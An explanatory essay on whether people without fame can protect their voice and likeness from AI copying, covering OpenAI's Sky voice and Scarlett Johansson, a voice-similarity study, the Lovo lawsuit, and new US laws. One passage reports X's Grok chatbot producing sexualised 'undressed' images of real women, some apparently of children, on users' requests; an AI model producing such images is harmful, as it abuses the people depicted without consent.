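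OpenAI's intent is harder to settle. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, told the Post that Mira Murati alone decided on the voices, and that Altman was on a world tour during much of the casting. Jang had also worked with a film director on the chatbot's personality. If a user asked the chatbot to be his girlfriend, it was meant to let him down gently by saying "consider me a cheerleader not a participant". In *Her*, by contrast, Samantha falls in love with her owner, so this is some evidence that OpenAI wasn't following the film, at least in 2023.

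None of this evidence rules out a private preference for a voice like Samantha's. A company that wanted one would be unlikely to say so on a flier, and someone who loved the film could pick the audition that most resembled it without telling the actress why. NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) lists as still unknown whether Altman privately told the casting team to take Johansson as an inspiration. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Post that Altman's "her" post and his two approaches to Johansson counted against the company. Humphrey asked why OpenAI would contact her two days before the launch if it was content with a different woman's voice.

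### How similar was it?

NPR asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to measure how closely Sky resembled Johansson. The researchers, led by the computer scientist Visar Berisha, compared Sky's audio from OpenAI's demonstrations with the voices of about 600 professional actresses, using several AI models that score how alike two voices are. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky's than those of 98% of the other actresses, but Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's often scored closer than hers.

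The laboratory also estimated the length of the throat, mouth and nasal passages that would produce each voice, and got the same result for both women. But it found that Sky's voice is slightly higher and a little less breathy than Johansson's. Sky is also more expressive than Johansson was in *Her*, and far more expressive than she is in ordinary speech. Berisha concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical".

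Even at 98%, about a dozen actresses in the sample sounded more like Sky than Johansson did. More than 400 people answered OpenAI's casting call. If half of them were women, and their voices varied about as much as those in the study, roughly four would have sounded that much like Johansson by chance. This estimate is crude, and asking for warm, youngish voices would probably raise the number. The study therefore confirms that Johansson's friends heard a real resemblance, but it cannot show whether that resemblance was deliberate or a coincidence.

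The researchers compared voices and did not survey users, so their work doesn't show whether listeners were misled. Listeners could notice a resemblance without believing that Johansson had taken the job. Given the film and Altman's post, some people probably did believe it, though nobody seems to have counted them. Altman came close to conceding this at a conference that month, when he said of the voice, "It's not her voice. It's not supposed to be," and then apologised for the confusion.

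On the first step, then, the evidence shows that OpenAI used a voice close to Johansson's after she had turned the company down. It does not prove the stronger claim that OpenAI took something from her, which weakens Sky as an example of misuse. But the public learned even this much because two letters from lawyers prompted OpenAI to publish its account, a national newspaper examined the casting records, and a public broadcaster commissioned a laboratory analysis. An unknown woman who heard her own voice coming out of a chatbot would probably still not know what had happened.

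### Did the quick withdrawal show that she was safe?

OpenAI paused Sky within a week of the demonstration. A critic could fairly say that Johansson was well protected, perhaps better than the law required, because the company gave up a voice it insisted it had every right to use.

The obvious reply is that her fame and lawyers got her that result. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI asked to use Scarlett Johansson’s voice* (2024), OpenAI had already paused the voice when she threatened legal action on the Monday. So the company gave way to private letters from her lawyers and a week of jokes and headlines, before she had commented publicly. It is impossible to say how much each contributed, but most people couldn't arrange either.

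Variety reported a similar case in November 2023, in which Johansson had taken legal action over an advertisement on X for an app called Lisa AI. The 22-second video opened with real footage of her on the set of *Black Widow*, then switched to AI-generated pictures and an imitation of her voice recommending the app. The small print included a disclaimer that the images had nothing to do with her. Her representatives said she had never endorsed the product, and the advertisement was gone from X by the time Variety's story appeared.

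Lisa AI would have been a much better example for her argument than Sky. The advertiser used her name, face and voice to sell something, which could not have been a coincidence. Even with her resources, she could not prevent this clear misuse, although she could end it quickly. Both episodes therefore support her comparison between herself and other people, provided that other people do find removal harder.

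### What can a less famous person use?

How vulnerable a person is depends largely on where they live, because the right of publicity comes mostly from state law. It also depends on whether someone copied the voice or hired a soundalike.

Bette Midler's case against Ford shows how fame can matter in law. Noonan (1988) recounts in the federal appeals court's opinion, *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, that after Midler refused, Ford's advertising agency went to Ula Hedwig, who had been one of her backup singers for ten years. The agency played Hedwig Midler's record and told her to "sound as much as possible" like it. Many of Hedwig's friends told her they had thought Midler was singing.

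California's statute did not help Midler because it covers the use of a person's own voice, and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. The judges instead found a remedy in the state's common law, which courts develop case by case. To get that remedy, a singer has to show that her voice is "widely known" and that the imitation was deliberate.

Johansson would have had a decent argument under that rule, although she is mainly an actor. Mitch Glazier, head of the American record industry's trade association, told the Post that she might have a strong case. She would have had difficulty proving deliberate imitation, because Hedwig had explicit instructions to imitate and the Sky actress, by her own account, had none. A schoolteacher with a pleasant voice would fail before the question of imitation arose, because her voice isn't widely known.

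An actor may do better if a company copies her actual voice. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two working voice actors in New York, sued the voice-generation company Lovo on 16 May 2024, four days before Johansson's statement. They say that anonymous users of the freelance marketplace Fiverr, who turned out to be from Lovo, paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400 for recordings. The buyers told Lehrman the recordings were for research only and told Sage hers were internal test scripts for radio advertisements. Lovo then sold clones of the two voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. The actors found out when they heard a podcast whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman.

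In July 2025 the federal judge in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* let the plaintiffs' main claim go forward (Oetken, 2025). New York's Civil Rights Law forbids using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent, and it doesn't require the person to be famous. Oetken rejected Lovo's argument that the law excludes digital replicas of living people because a section added in 2021 mentions only replicas of the dead. He reasoned that New York's courts had already applied the older sections to computer-generated images of living people, so legislators didn't need to mention the living in the new one.

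The judge dismissed most of the federal claims. Copyright protects a particular recording, but not the voice in it. Trademark law protects signs that identify who made a product, and he found that the actors' voices were the product itself. He said explicitly that the actors' lack of fame was not why the trademark claims failed.

So an ordinary New Yorker has a legal right against a company that clones her voice to make money. That right does not cover a former partner who acts out of spite, because he or she is neither advertising nor trading. Oetken was also deciding only whether the case could continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so he did not find that Lovo had broken the law.

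He may never make one. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that he halted the case in May 2026 after Lovo filed for bankruptcy, listing assets of $245,224. The actors' lawyers had sent their first letter in August 2023, and Lovo replied that it had removed the two voices, which the actors dispute. Johansson's lawyers also began with letters, and OpenAI withdrew Sky within days. Lehrman and Sage had lawyers, a favourable ruling and much better evidence of copying than Johansson did, but after nearly three years they were still waiting on a bankrupt company. Their case supports her comparison more strongly than anything in her own.

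### Intimate images

The law has changed most on the danger she described to Dowd, that of a former partner publishing fake pornography. In May 2025, ten months after that interview, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish real or AI-faked intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Since 19 May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Any victim, famous or not, can make the request without a lawyer.

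This partly addresses her complaint that a deepfake taken down in one place "pops up somewhere else", but each platform has to clear only its own service, and a foreign site may ignore the rule. The Act also does not cover cloned voices, and it would not have applied to the Lisa AI advertisement or the 2025 video about Kanye West.

Its definition of an intimate image depends largely on nudity or sexual conduct, and the gap this left became obvious within months. In the last days of 2025, users of X began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress them. Grok posted the results in public, often showing the women in bikinis. Reuters described a musician in Rio de Janeiro who had posted a New Year's Eve picture of herself in a red dress. When she protested about what users had done with it, others asked Grok for more explicit versions.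 The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

X announced in mid-January that it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot and Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation. The 48-hour rule would not take effect for another four months, and many of the bikini pictures would probably have fallen outside it.

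This is good evidence for Johansson's conclusion, and it doesn't depend on the Sky episode. The victims were mostly not famous, the software needed only one photograph, and the resemblance had no innocent explanation. Complaining brought the musician more abuse, whereas Johansson's lawyers got the Sky voice withdrawn. But not everyone is equally vulnerable, since users aimed these requests overwhelmingly at women, as the makers of fake pornography had done in 2018.

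### A federal right, and the actress behind Sky

The NO FAKES Act comes closest to the law Johansson has asked for. It would give every individual, famous or not, a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and appearance (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). People and companies that made or distributed an unauthorised replica would be liable. Platforms would have to take down deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed (Roll Call, 2026, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*). This takedown duty might help someone who can't afford to sue more than the right itself would.

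The committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, as its sponsors announced in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), a statement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked it on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). It had not become law by early December, and if Congress does not pass it before the session ends at the start of January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

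The bill may not have helped Johansson in the dispute over Sky. If the Post's account is right, Sky replicated the voice of the actress who recorded it, with her consent. To cover Sky, a law would have to give people rights over voices that merely resemble theirs, which would harm the actress by restricting how she could use her own voice.

The actress who voiced Sky was arguably the least protected person in the affair. She isn't famous, and her agent would speak to the Post only anonymously, out of concern for the actress's safety. OpenAI withdrew her voice although nobody had shown that she did anything wrong. In a statement, she wrote that the backlash "feels personal being that it's just my natural voice", and that people who know her well had never compared her to Johansson. Johansson never criticised her, but any concern about people without fame or power losing control of their own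 voices has to include this actress.

Oetken saw the same danger when he rejected the trademark claim against Lovo. He gave the example of a new voice actor who happens to sound very much like Lehrman or Sage. Because trademark law does not require intent, their theory would let them sue the newcomer for sounding like them. The rule in Midler's case avoids this by requiring deliberate imitation, and Oetken applied New York's law to a company that had copied the plaintiffs' own voices.

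A new federal right could bring the problem back indirectly. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) put a platform's possible liability at up to $750,000 per work. A company facing that sum might well remove a voice as soon as a celebrity complained, before learning whose it was. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by requiring the complainant to prove copying or deliberate imitation. The Sky actress could then keep working, but Johansson would have had to prove something the casting records do not show.
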